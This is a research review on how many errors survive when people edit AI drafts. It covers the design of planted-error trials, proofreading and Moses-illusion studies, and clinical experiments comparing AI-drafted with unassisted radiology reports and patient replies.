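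Because the errors are concealed, participants can't fully consent beforehand, but the consent form can say that the materials vary in quality and that a full explanation will follow. At the end, researchers should first ask participants what they thought the study was about and whether they suspected planted errors, because the answers are worthless once people know. They should then show each participant every planted error they saw, with the correct fact beside it, so that nobody leaves believing a false claim. They should also disclose any false label and offer to delete the person's data. If participants are coworkers, it makes sense to delay this conversation until all of them have finished. Employers should never see individual scores, since a doctor who missed a planted overdose could face consequences at work.

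### Counting and scoring the errors

Graders should check every statement in every reply against the record, without knowing which arm the reply came from. In the trial listed by Syfrah, for example, blinded reviewers use a rubric developed by experts. Blinding is hard to maintain if edited replies are several times longer than unassisted ones, as they were in the experiment with radiation oncologists. Asking graders to guess the arm of each reply will show how well the blinding worked.

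After this open check, a second person compares each edited reply with its draft and the list of seeded errors to sort its errors into seeded, natural and introduced ones. Some edits need a classification rule set in advance. For example, a doctor who deletes the sentence about the antibiotic removes a false statement but introduces an omission. A doctor who changes "ten" to "five" replaces the seeded error with a new one.

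Graders should not see the list of planted errors during the open check. McAleese and colleagues found that graders agreed more when they had a description of the bug, and here the list would help only with the edited replies. Graders would catch nearly all the planted errors but overlook some of the unassisted writers' own mistakes, so editing would look worse than it is. An automated checker that finds planted errors more reliably than other errors, as GPT-5.1 did with citations, would cause the same bias. Laban and colleagues found factual errors even in emails that people had edited without AI, and they treat their counts as minimums because they relied partly on automated detection.

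Experimenters score participants in three main ways. One is scoring **by correction**, which means checking whether the error is still in the final document. Only this method yields a retention rate. Laban and colleagues used a version of it when they measured the percentage of inaccurate suggestions that people kept out of their emails.

Scoring **by flagging** counts the errors that participants mark. In a separate task, Laban and colleagues had people label each AI-written passage in a finished email as verified, incorrect or not sure. Flags show whether someone noticed an error, whereas an editor may delete a false sentence just because it is dull. But asking for flags tells people to look for errors, and flagging an error doesn't correct it. Researchers also need a rule for flags that cover only part of an error. Belikova and Rykov examined cases where one annotator's marks lay inside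 the area others had marked. A rule requiring identical boundaries gave these marks an average score of 0.03 out of 1, while a rule accepting any mark inside the area gave them 1. The second rule would also give full credit for highlighting a single letter, so it is better to have participants say what is wrong.

**A grade for the whole document** measures clarity and tone, which are often the reason for using a draft. In *From Use to Oversight*, two researchers graded cover letters for relevance, flow and tone, and agreed well (weighted kappa between 0.70 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their grades did not cover the planted errors, which the researchers measured separately with the grammar checker Grammarly and by counting the flawed suggestions that people accepted. This count is not a retention rate, because a writer can accept a suggestion and then fix it.

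### How many documents are needed

The averages from the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, 0.27 errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, show how large a trial has to be. The standard deviations, which measure how much reports varied, were 0.52 and 0.78. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reports in each arm must be

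(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52² + 0.78²) / (0.38 − 0.27)² ≈ 570

With 30 reports in one group of that pilot study and 29 in the other, the chance was roughly 10%. Even if drafts had eliminated every error, a study this small would have detected the improvement only about three times in four. The pilot's failure to find a significant difference in errors is therefore almost no evidence about whether there is one.

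The figure of 570 is enough only if every report is independent, but reports by the same reader resemble one another because some readers are more careful than others. If each reader works in one arm and writes *m* reports, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between readers. With 20 reports per reader and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 1,110 reports and 56 readers in each arm. A crossover needs fewer because each reader's general carefulness cancels out, but readers can still differ in how much a draft helps or harms them.

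A difference seen in a small pilot is also a poor basis for choosing a sample size. In the eight-person pilot for *From Use to Oversight*, flawed suggestions made up 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the writing assistant, and 11% of those accepted by people who had also learned how it works. The researchers based their sample size on that gap, but in the full experiment, with 48 people, the difference went the other way. It is better to use a difference that would matter in practice. If one extra error in every 20 documents would matter, the difference to detect is 0.05 errors per document, and with the same standard deviations each arm needs about 2,760 documents.

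### A trial that would answer the question

The following design assumes that an audit has found errors in about 15% of current drafts.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 312 primary care doctors, 208 who hear that AI wrote the drafts and 104 who hear that a colleague did |
| Cases | 40 invented patient messages, each with a record that exposes the planted error |
| Each doctor's work | 20 replies from a blank page and 20 from drafts, in random order of blocks |
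| Drafts | 17 clean and three with one planted error each. Across doctors, every case appears unassisted, with a clean draft and with a flawed one |
| Errors | False statements and omissions at several levels of severity, half of them copied from real drafts. Three specialists agree on each |
| Instructions | "You are responsible for the reply you send", with no warning about errors |
| Grading | Two blinded graders check every reply in full, and a third person then applies the list of planted errors |
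| Main outcome | Net error difference among doctors who hear that AI wrote the drafts |
| Other outcomes | Retention rate by type of error and by label, introduced errors, potential harm, and time |

The 208 doctors in the main comparison would write 4,160 replies by each method. This is about 50% more than the 2,760 needed to detect a difference of 0.05, to allow for doctors differing in how drafts affect them. The radiology figures are only a rough guide to how much replies to patients vary, so the researchers should recalculate the number of replies needed after the first few dozen doctors, without looking at which method is ahead.

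If the 95% confidence interval for the net error difference is entirely above zero, editing leaves more errors than writing from scratch. Any harm is too small to matter, by the chosen standard, if the interval is entirely below 0.05. With 624 flawed drafts in the main comparison, the experiment would also estimate the retention rate to within about four percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between doctors.

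Grading would cost the most. The doctors would produce 12,480 replies, and the two graders, each spending three minutes on every reply, would need about 1,250 hours in total.

Better drafts would make retention harder to measure. If only 1% of drafts had errors, the 208 doctors would see about 42 flawed drafts in total, and the margin of error on the retention rate would grow to about 15 percentage points. The researchers could still compare the two writing methods at that error rate, but to measure retention they would need another group of doctors who see flawed drafts more often than they would in practice.

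## Proofreading research: how many planted errors people find in human text

Psychologists and journal editors planted errors in human writing long before anyone edited an AI draft. Their experiments give a first idea of the retention rate to expect, which depends heavily on the kind of error. Readers miss about 10% of misspelt words but about 70% of the serious flaws in a research paper. Most of these readers knew that their task was to find errors, which gave them an advantage over someone editing a draft.

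### Misspelt words and wrong words

Misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "trcak" for "track", are the easiest errors to find. The reader only has to see that the letters don't form a word. A slip that produces a different real word, such as "trial" for "trail", is harder to find, because the reader has to notice that the word doesn't fit the sentence.

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) asked one group to look for non-words and another to look for wrong words. Everyone proofread 90 sentences, 30 of which contained an error, and after each one answered whether it had a spelling error. The group looking for non-words found 89% of them, and the group looking for wrong words found 81%. Each group wrongly flagged no more than about 4% of the correct sentences.

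The conditions were very favorable for finding errors. Readers knew which kind to look for, saw only one sentence at a time, and were shown "INCORRECT!" for three seconds after each wrong answer. Most earlier experiments used long passages, and the researchers generally told people to hurry because they would otherwise have found nearly every error. Some errors were still easier to miss than others. Schotter and colleagues recount that readers missed "grean" for the common word "green" more often than "sleat" for the rarer "sleet", and "mail" for "male" more often than "mile" for "male". *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* found a similar variation in natural mistakes, with readers paying more attention to some types of grammatical error than to others.

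An eye tracker recorded how people read. Each group first read error-free sentences for meaning, then proofread different ones. When proofreading, the group looking for non-words slowed from 327 words a minute to 299, and the group looking for wrong words slowed from 304 to 226. Readers paused longer at a non-word than at a wrong word when they first reached it, but they went back to 46% of the wrong words, compared with 28% of the non-words.

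People looking for wrong words also spent extra time on correct but unexpected words, such as "roses" in a sentence about a gardener pulling up weeds, while people looking for non-words did not. Readers evidently match their checking to the errors they expect, so someone who reads a draft for typing mistakes may never test whether its words make sense together. Checking spelling can also hinder understanding. In *One page of text*, another eye-tracking experiment, people who checked spelling took longer than people reading normally, yet scored lower on comprehension. Checking spelling is a poor way to check an AI draft, since language models seldom make typing mistakes.

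### Errors in one's own writing

Many writers believe they can't see mistakes in their own text. If they are right, an AI draft has one advantage over writing from scratch, because someone else's text is easier to check.

In the first part of a two-part experiment from 1993, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by another student, or another student's essay that they had already read in an error-free version. A typical error was "the best part of student like is socializing". Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones, but they found more errors in another student's essay if they had read the correct version first. The second part, with a gap of two weeks instead of 20 minutes, suggested that people miss errors in their own text because they are extremely familiar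 with it, not because they wrote it.

Other research on familiarity is contradictory. According to *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, some experiments found that people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had already read it, while another found that they missed more errors. The materials may explain the difference, since the experiment in which people missed more tested them on isolated sentences instead of the whole essay. Typing out a passage helped people notice misspellings in it later, but writing their own essay from its information did not.

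These results suggest that editors will catch more slips in AI drafts than in their own prose. Missing one's own slips raises *w*, the number of errors in unassisted documents, which favours editing. The benefit probably doesn't extend far beyond slips. If a doctor means seven days but types "ten", another reader would catch the error. But a doctor who wrongly believes the course is ten days will write "ten" in a reply and approve it in a draft. The advantage may also shrink as the editor rereads and reworks the draft, because the text becomes familiar.

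### False statements that contradict what readers know

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. In the *Moses illusion*, as psychologists call it, people overlook a premise that contradicts something they know. Such a premise is more like a wrong fact in a draft than a misspelling is, because the sentence reads well and only one term in it is false.

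Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants who were warned that some questions might be unanswerable still answered 52% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong. The illusion disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses". It weakened when the questions were rewritten as true-or-false statements with the false name at the front, and people then missed 26.5% of the errors.

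Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people in total. Each person answered 40 trivia questions, half of which had a false premise, and could always choose an option such as "This question can't be answered in this form." People missed 49% of the false premises in the first experiment and 53% in the second. The second experiment also tested whether people knew the facts, for example by asking which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Even when people answered correctly, they had missed the corresponding false premise about 52% of the time.

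Carelessness explains only a small part of this. In the third experiment, some students gained 30 cents for every correct answer and lost 30 for every wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They missed 40% of the false premises, while students with no money at stake missed 48%.

The second experiment comes close to comparing writing with editing. When people had to produce facts themselves, 73% of their answers were right and 27% were wrong or blank. When they were given false versions, they missed 53% of them. At these rates, editing would leave more errors than writing only if more than about half of the drafted facts were false (0.27 / 0.53).

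That average combines two opposite cases. People who know a fact would write it correctly themselves, so every false version they let through in a draft adds an error, while a correct draft can only help people who don't know the fact. Doctors answering patients know most of the relevant facts or can look them up, and they can leave out what remains uncertain, so their break-even point should be far lower than one half.

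#### Why people miss them

People miss the false word even though they read it. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) cite word-by-word reading times showing that readers spent, if anything, longer on a false term when they failed to notice it. According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that readers first roughly compare the sentence with what they know, and inspect it carefully only if that comparison turns up a possible mismatch. Moses passes the rough comparison because he has so much in common with Noah. Both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water.

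If this is right, a planted error can survive even when it is easy to check, because nobody starts checking. The account also fits evidence, cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach, that people catch more false premises when a text is harder to read, and AI drafts are usually very easy to read.

Expertise helps people notice such errors. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) examined whether people still overlook them in their own field, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the result as evidence that expertise reduces the illusion. Broad general knowledge seems to protect people less. In one comparison, older adults fell for the illusion more often than younger ones, which surprised the researchers.

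Missing an error can also change what people believe afterwards. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked a false premise were more likely to use it later to answer a general knowledge question, even when they had known the right answer before. A doctor who leaves a wrong dose in one reply might therefore write it unaided in the next. Bottoms and colleagues also think the usual analyses underestimate the Moses illusion, because researchers often test people's knowledge after the distorted questions and exclude the facts they get wrong. Some of those people presumably knew the fact until they read the false version.

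### Flaws in research papers

Reviewers for scientific journals resemble professional editors more than students in a laboratory do, because they are experts, read whole documents, and choose how long to spend. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received the same three papers over the course of the study. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors of method to each paper.

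Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that *BMJ* reviewers without training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript, so haste can't be the whole reason for the missed errors. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

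A flaw that a reviewer misses isn't quite the same as an error left in a document, because reviewers report problems instead of correcting them. A reviewer who has already found a fatal flaw may also see no point in listing eight more, so some probably noticed more than they wrote down. But the reviewers who accepted the papers had the most reason to list everything that needed fixing, and they found fewer errors than those who rejected them.

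Training made little difference. The trial compared a face-to-face course, a self-taught package and no training. Both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but six months later there was no sign of a benefit, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work.

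A paper's conclusion also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of the same trial. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers detected more errors when the treatment had made no difference, and gave the identical methods a higher score when it had worked. Presumably a welcome conclusion gave them less reason to look for faults. An editor who agrees with the general advice in a draft may likewise check its details less closely.

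### Radiology reports

The most useful recent figures come from Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, published in 2026. Twelve radiologists at a range of career stages proofread 100 Chinese emergency reports. Half the reports were correct, and the other half contained 64 planted errors, with no more than two in any report. The researchers gave the same reports to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, once with instructions alone and once with six example reports as well. Here is the share of errors found, with the radiologists' results pooled by seniority:

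| Type of error | Senior radiologists | Attending radiologists | Residents | DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | DeepSeek-R1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 75% | 67% | 44% | 25% | 100% |
| Wrong or inserted word | 88% | 59% | 41% | 25% | 50% |
| Spelling | 77% | 64% | 54% | 64% | 79% |
| Wrong side of the body | 88% | 75% | 57% | 94% | 89% |
| Other, such as wrong units or dates | 77% | 65% | 23% | 67% | 92% |
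| All errors | 81% | 68% | 45% | 61% | 84% |

Seniority mattered more than the type of error. The residents (doctors in training) missed more than half of the errors, while the senior radiologists missed about a fifth. Individual detection rates varied even more widely, from 36% to 94%. The retention rate in an editing experiment could therefore vary widely depending on who takes part. Each cell in the model's columns is based on at most 18 errors, so the differences between error types there are only suggestive.

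DeepSeek-R1, when given examples, did about as well as the senior radiologists, and it is no longer among the strongest models. Shen and colleagues also cite tests of older models. GPT-4 found 82.7% of errors in general radiology reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 89% of factual errors in reports of head scans, compared with 33% to 69% for human readers.

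Many of the planted errors made a report contradict itself, for example by placing a bone fragment first in the left little finger and then in the right one. These detection rates are therefore probably too high for errors that are consistent throughout a document.

Two further tests in the same study used natural errors. Of 100 reports from two other hospitals, 50 had failed quality control and contained 60 errors in total. An attending radiologist found 72% of these errors and a resident found 62%, no worse than their colleagues did with planted errors. But quality control had already flagged these 50 reports, so their errors may have been easier to find than most.

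The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 ordinary reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed 117 of the errors it flagged. Radiologists had therefore left about 0.15 errors per report, not counting any the model missed. Of the 117 errors, 56 were omissions and six named the wrong side of the body. Of the 64 planted errors, only 12 were omissions and 18 named the wrong side, the type radiologists found most often. The planted errors were therefore somewhat easier to find than the ones radiologists actually make.

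### What happens when errors are rare

The texts in all of these experiments contained far more errors than ordinary documents do. In the spelling test, one sentence in three had an error. Half the trivia questions and half the radiology reports also had errors, and every manuscript sent to the *BMJ* reviewers had 14. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as radiologists did with cancers on mammograms.

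There is some evidence that the same happens with text. Bottoms and colleagues varied how many of their questions had a false premise, and people were better at catching them when they were more common. This tested written sentences directly, but they were trivia questions, and a person editing a letter reads differently. The study doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a document with one error every few pages.

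The effect of rarity could be large. If it raised the miss rate for wrong words by a factor of two and a half, as it did for mammograms, the readers who missed 19% in the laboratory would miss almost half. The miss rate for the Moses illusion is already about half, so it could at most double.

A reported error is also less likely to be real when errors are rare. When half of the radiology reports were flawed, DeepSeek-R1, given examples, was right about more than 90% of the errors it reported. In the 800 ordinary reports, only 117 of its 207 flags were correct. Likewise, an editor who checks a doubtful sentence in a mostly correct draft will usually find that it was right, and may check less often as a result.

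### Which errors are likely to survive editing

Non-words should seldom survive proofreading, and AI drafts contain few of them. The errors to worry about are correctly spelt, fit their sentence and are close to the truth. For example, a doctor might miss "ten days" written for a seven-day course of antibiotics, because ten-day courses exist, but would probably notice "ten months" immediately. By the same reasoning, a wrong drug name is more likely to survive if it belongs to a drug of the same class as the right one.

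The position of an error in its sentence probably also affects whether readers notice it. If "ten days" is wrong, "Take the tablets for ten days" puts the error where the reader's attention is, whereas "Once you have finished your ten-day course, come in for a blood test" puts it in a premise while the reader thinks about the blood test. Erickson and Mattson found that people missed fewer errors when the false name was moved to the front of a statement, but the task also changed from answering a question to judging whether a statement was true, so either change could be responsible.

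It is harder to predict how often editors will miss omissions. The radiologists found 62% of them, about the same as for other errors, but many of these omissions left a trace, such as an abnormality that the report described but did not mention in its conclusion. A reply that never warns about a rash contains nothing that looks wrong. The *BMJ* reviewers' task was more similar, because they had to think of what a sound study would have included, and they were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the research. Omissions without a trace should therefore be among the errors that editors miss most often. Testing whether editors of AI drafts retain these types of error more than others requires experiments on the drafts themselves.

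People may also leave in a larger share of errors when editing than when proofreading, because finding an error on request is easier than noticing one while doing something else. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* gives an idea of how much a specific request can help. Early-career researchers used an online tool that took them through nine aspects of reporting in each of 119 manuscripts. They identified 84% of the inadequately reported items, while the journals' usual reviewers, who had no such tool, identified 19%. The early-career researchers also objected to more of the adequate items (37%, against 20% for the usual reviewers), so part of the gain came from a greater readiness to object. But the usual reviewers criticised adequate items about as often as inadequate ones, so their criticism gave almost no indication of whether an item was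 adequate.

People asked to find errors read more slowly, reread doubtful words and check each one against its context. Someone editing a draft also has to think about tone, order and length, and may do none of this unless a sentence already looks wrong. Someone writing from scratch doesn't need to suspect an error before checking a fact. For example, a doctor writing a reply from scratch needs to know how long the course of antibiotics is before typing a number, and will probably open the prescription to find out, while a doctor editing a draft that already includes a number can finish the reply without checking it.

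## Clinical experiments that compare drafted with unassisted documents

In several clinical experiments, doctors or medical students produced the same kind of document with and without an AI draft. The edited documents were usually at least as accurate as the unassisted ones, and most left out less. The main exception is a study of retina specialists, in which graders saw more potential for harm in the edited replies than in those the specialists wrote alone. Researchers planted errors in the drafts in only one experiment. In the others, the drafts contained errors the AI had made itself, so the results depend heavily on how good the AI system was.

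### Planted errors in chest CT reports

The experiment by Acosta and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. A board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans, working from drafts for half and from the standard normal template for the other half. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting the findings from each scan's original report into that same template. For half the scans, it also introduced one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the 59 signed reports.

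Reports averaged 0.27 errors with drafts (eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (11 in 29). If each error is treated as an independent event, these counts are compatible with anything from 72% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. Acosta and colleagues also compared the template reports with those from flawed drafts and with those from clean drafts. They found no significant difference in either comparison, but each draft group had only about 15 reports.

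The median time per report fell from 573 seconds to 435. One reader's median fell only slightly, and their average rose from 947 seconds to 1,015, presumably because a few drafts took very long to correct. The readers were asked how likely they were to recommend the system to colleagues, and answered 5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

The design gave the drafts an important advantage because the clean ones repeated what another radiologist had seen on the scan. A reader could learn from the draft about a nodule they would otherwise have missed, whereas a real AI system would have to find the nodule itself. The highlighting of abnormal findings and the comparison group's all-normal template probably favoured the drafts too. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

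These readers seem to have removed most of the planted errors, which is surprising given the results of an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The results may differ partly because the first ten mammogram suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, whereas every second draft the CT readers saw was flawed. The mammogram readers also gave a single rating for each case rather than editing a document, and none of them worked without suggestions.

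### Radiology reports with natural errors

Later, larger radiology experiments used the AI systems' own errors instead of planted ones. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight readers, from medical students to residents with about four years' experience, report on the same 35 chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. The readers typed reports in their own words in one session, filled in an empty template in another, and corrected a template that an AI model had filled in in another. The researchers told them that the model was a work in progress and could make mistakes.

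| | Own words | Empty template | Template filled in by AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with six experts (kappa; 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Seconds per X-ray | 88 | 37 | 25 | – |

The readers in Acosta and colleagues' study never started from a blank page, so it was unclear whether their template affected the number of errors. In this study, an empty template more than halved the time taken but hardly affected accuracy. If the same is true of CT reports, 0.38 errors per report is a fair estimate of those readers' error rate with no starting text.

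The AI model's unedited templates agreed with the experts more closely than the templates readers had edited. On average, the readers' changes did more harm than good, although the edited templates were still more accurate than those the readers produced alone. Khoobi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that readers examined the suggestions critically, but if they did, their criticism was often mistaken. The model was trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the same hospital, an advantage that a system bought from outside would not have. Half the readers were novices, who gained the most from the model's help.

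*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a similar comparison in routine hospital work. Two junior radiologists independently wrote a report for each patient, one starting from an AI draft, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release. The juniors' reports averaged 4.36 for quality and 4.30 for agreement with drafts, compared with 4.12 and 4.14 without them. This is good evidence that drafts helped, but average scores don't show how many false statements the juniors left in. Other studies measure only speed. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported an average of 13 minutes per CT scan with an editable AI report and 26 minutes without one, but the researchers left accuracy for a separate evaluation.

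An older experiment shows that the share of errors an editor must remove to match unassisted writing can depend heavily on where the drafts are used. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, asked 16 radiologists to find errors in chest X-ray reports without telling them whether a radiologist or the researchers' AI system had written each one. For abnormal X-rays from Indian hospitals, they found 0.12 errors per AI report and 0.15 per human report. For abnormal X-rays from an American hospital, they found 0.41 per AI report and 0.13 per human report. By the break-even formula, and assuming that editors introduce no errors, someone editing the Indian drafts could leave in every error and do no worse than the original radiologists, while someone editing the American drafts would have to remove more than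 two thirds of the errors.

Tanno and colleagues then had other radiologists compare the corrected AI reports with the original human ones. At least one of two raters thought the corrected report was as good or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones. Before correction, the figures for the same cases were 63% and 54%. The people correcting the reports had instructions to look for errors, so their task was closer to proofreading than to ordinary editing. Some corrections made the text worse. For example, one replaced a whole sentence with the single word "Cardiomegaly".

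### Replies to patients

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Most graded unedited drafts or tracked how clinicians used a drafting tool at work, and few compared edited drafts with replies that doctors wrote alone. In one that did, 1,455 people from a patient advisory committee preferred lightly edited AI drafts to doctors' replies. But patients often can't tell whether a reply is medically correct.

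#### Oncologists

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each of the six oncologists answered 26 of the 100 messages unaided and then from GPT-4's drafts. They shortened the drafts only slightly, from an average of 169 words to 160. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, says 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing. The oncologists warned of severe harm or death in 7.7% of their assessments.

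The drafts added general information about the illness, advice on what patients could do for themselves, and instructions in case their condition got worse. They more often left out the instruction to come in and what the doctor would do next, and editing hardly changed this.

It is hard to say whether the lost instructions were errors, because two oncologists answering the same message by hand agreed on its content little better than chance (a kappa of 0.10, against 0.52 with drafts). For a patient who needed to be seen that day, a curt reply that said so would be better than a friendly 160-word reply that didn't, but for a patient who didn't, the instruction would have caused a needless visit. Chen and colleagues didn't establish the right advice for each message, so their experiment shows that drafts change what doctors recommend, but not whether the change is for the better.

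#### Retina specialists

In *A Comparative Study of Responses to Retina Questions* (2024), Tailor, Dalvin and colleagues had thirteen specialists at four American centres write answers to 21 common questions, such as how long to wait before flying after surgery, and then edit ChatGPT-4's answers to the same questions. Editing took 185 seconds on average, against 289 for writing. Colleagues who didn't know where each answer came from rated the edited answers 3.86 out of 5 for quality and the specialists' own answers 3.23.

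Tailor and colleagues also had five specialists grade the answers for safety, with less encouraging results:

| Share of grades that found | Written by a specialist | Edited from a draft | ChatGPT-4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| Missing content | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Some possible harm | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| Medium or high likelihood of harm | 2% | 10% | 8% |

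Editing AI drafts more than halved the share of answers with something missing, but the edited answers were slightly more likely to contain something wrong and much more likely to be capable of causing harm. The specialists had just worked out their own answer to each question, which should have made mistakes in the draft easier to spot.

These percentages come from only about 50 grades for each kind of answer. The difference in incorrect content amounts to one or two grades, and the difference in possible harm to about six. Tailor and colleagues didn't test whether the edited and handwritten answers differed significantly in safety. The table also doesn't prove that editing made the drafts worse, because ChatGPT-4 produced three answers to each question, and the unedited answers that the graders saw weren't the ones that the specialists had edited.

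The specialists also knew that graders would compare the answers they wrote from scratch with those of language models, but not that anyone would grade the answers they edited, so they had more reason to be careful when writing. Tailor and colleagues offer two other explanations. Edited answers averaged 290 words and those written from scratch 139, so the edited ones had more text that could be wrong. The specialists may also have skimmed the drafts. If skimming is the cause, they saved some of their time by checking less carefully, which made the answers less safe.

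#### Ophthalmologists

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, obtained a more favourable result from nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital, who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o directly, and a third typed instructions telling the model how to change its draft. Other doctors from the group then rated all 432 answers without knowing which method had produced them.

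Raters scored both kinds of edited answer better than answers written from scratch for accuracy, completeness and safety. They judged answers written from scratch harmful 14 times, directly edited answers seven times and answers edited by instruction five times. These counts are small, so the gap could be partly luck, but the average safety ratings differed by more than chance would explain.

The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, against 335 for the directly edited ones. In one, a doctor told a patient who had asked about resting after surgery, "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." Raters considered this inaccurate and potentially harmful, no doubt because some daily activities are unsafe after an eye operation. The doctor surely knew that but didn't type it. Unpaid volunteers who answer 24 questions in a session, with no patient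 waiting for the reply, may write less than they would at work, which would make unassisted writing look worse. The length difference probably also weakened the blinding.

When doctors could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 (24%). The answers they changed took 50 seconds on average, about as long as the 52 seconds for writing from scratch. Almost all the time saved therefore came from drafts they sent unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. The experiment thus mostly compares GPT-4o's answers with brief answers written by doctors.

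The doctors caught some plain mistakes. One draft told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, although they do. A doctor editing directly changed "No" to "Yes". Another, editing by instruction, told the system to delete the sentence, which removed the false statement but also the direct answer to the patient's question. Other advice stayed in although the doctor disagreed with it. One doctor tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". That is a retained error if two weeks is right, but if surgeons legitimately differ, it is only an unplanned change to the advice patients get. Sharma and colleagues didn't list the errors in the drafts beforehand, so they can't say how many errors or unplanned changes remained.

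Editing by instruction was also a new source of errors. In five cases the model didn't do what the doctor had asked, for example deleting the second sentence of an answer instead of the third. Highlighting the changes helped doctors notice such mistakes. Revising an answer by instruction took 85 seconds on average, considerably longer than writing one.

### A randomized trial in cardiology

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, report the most convincing result in favour of AI help. They tested AMIE, an experimental Google system that runs on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the records of 107 real patients, most of whom had a suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists took part, and two of them assessed each patient. One of the two, chosen at random, could see AMIE's completed assessment and ask the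 system questions. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which was which.

They found clinically significant errors in 14 of the 107 assisted assessments (13.1%) and 26 of the unassisted ones (24.3%). Important content was missing from 19 assisted assessments and 40 unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The cardiologists said AMIE saved them time in about half the cases and slowed them down in 19%.

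The errors were produced by AMIE itself rather than inserted by researchers. In seven cases (6.5%), the cardiologist using it reported a false statement by AMIE that was probably clinically significant. AMIE once described excess muscle strands in a patient's left ventricle that no scan report mentioned, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. It also described two measurements of another patient's heart function as contradictory, because it didn't have the test dates and so couldn't determine that the patient had been treated in between.

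O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually spot such inventions. Their data can't establish this, because the cardiologists themselves reported the seven cases, and the count leaves out any false statement they missed. To find the retention rate, someone would have had to check all 107 of AMIE's assessments against the records and then look for the same errors in the final versions. But the net result doesn't depend on that rate. Any false statement that remained in a final version and mattered should be among the 14 flawed assessments, which are still far fewer than 26.

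The cardiologists in the trial filled in their own form with AMIE's version available beside it, which is slightly different from editing a draft. They had to decide what to copy, whereas an error in an editable draft stays unless someone removes it. They could also ask AMIE questions, which a doctor with an ordinary draft can't do. Both differences probably made errors easier to avoid.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the reduction in flawed assessments runs from 1 to 22 percentage points, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the 107 cases as unrelated, although only nine people wrote them up. The specialists' written comments, which the researchers summarised with another Gemini model, suggest that wrong diagnoses and mistakes about tests were about equally common with and without AMIE. The judges came from the centre that had helped to refine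 AMIE, although other specialists had done that work.

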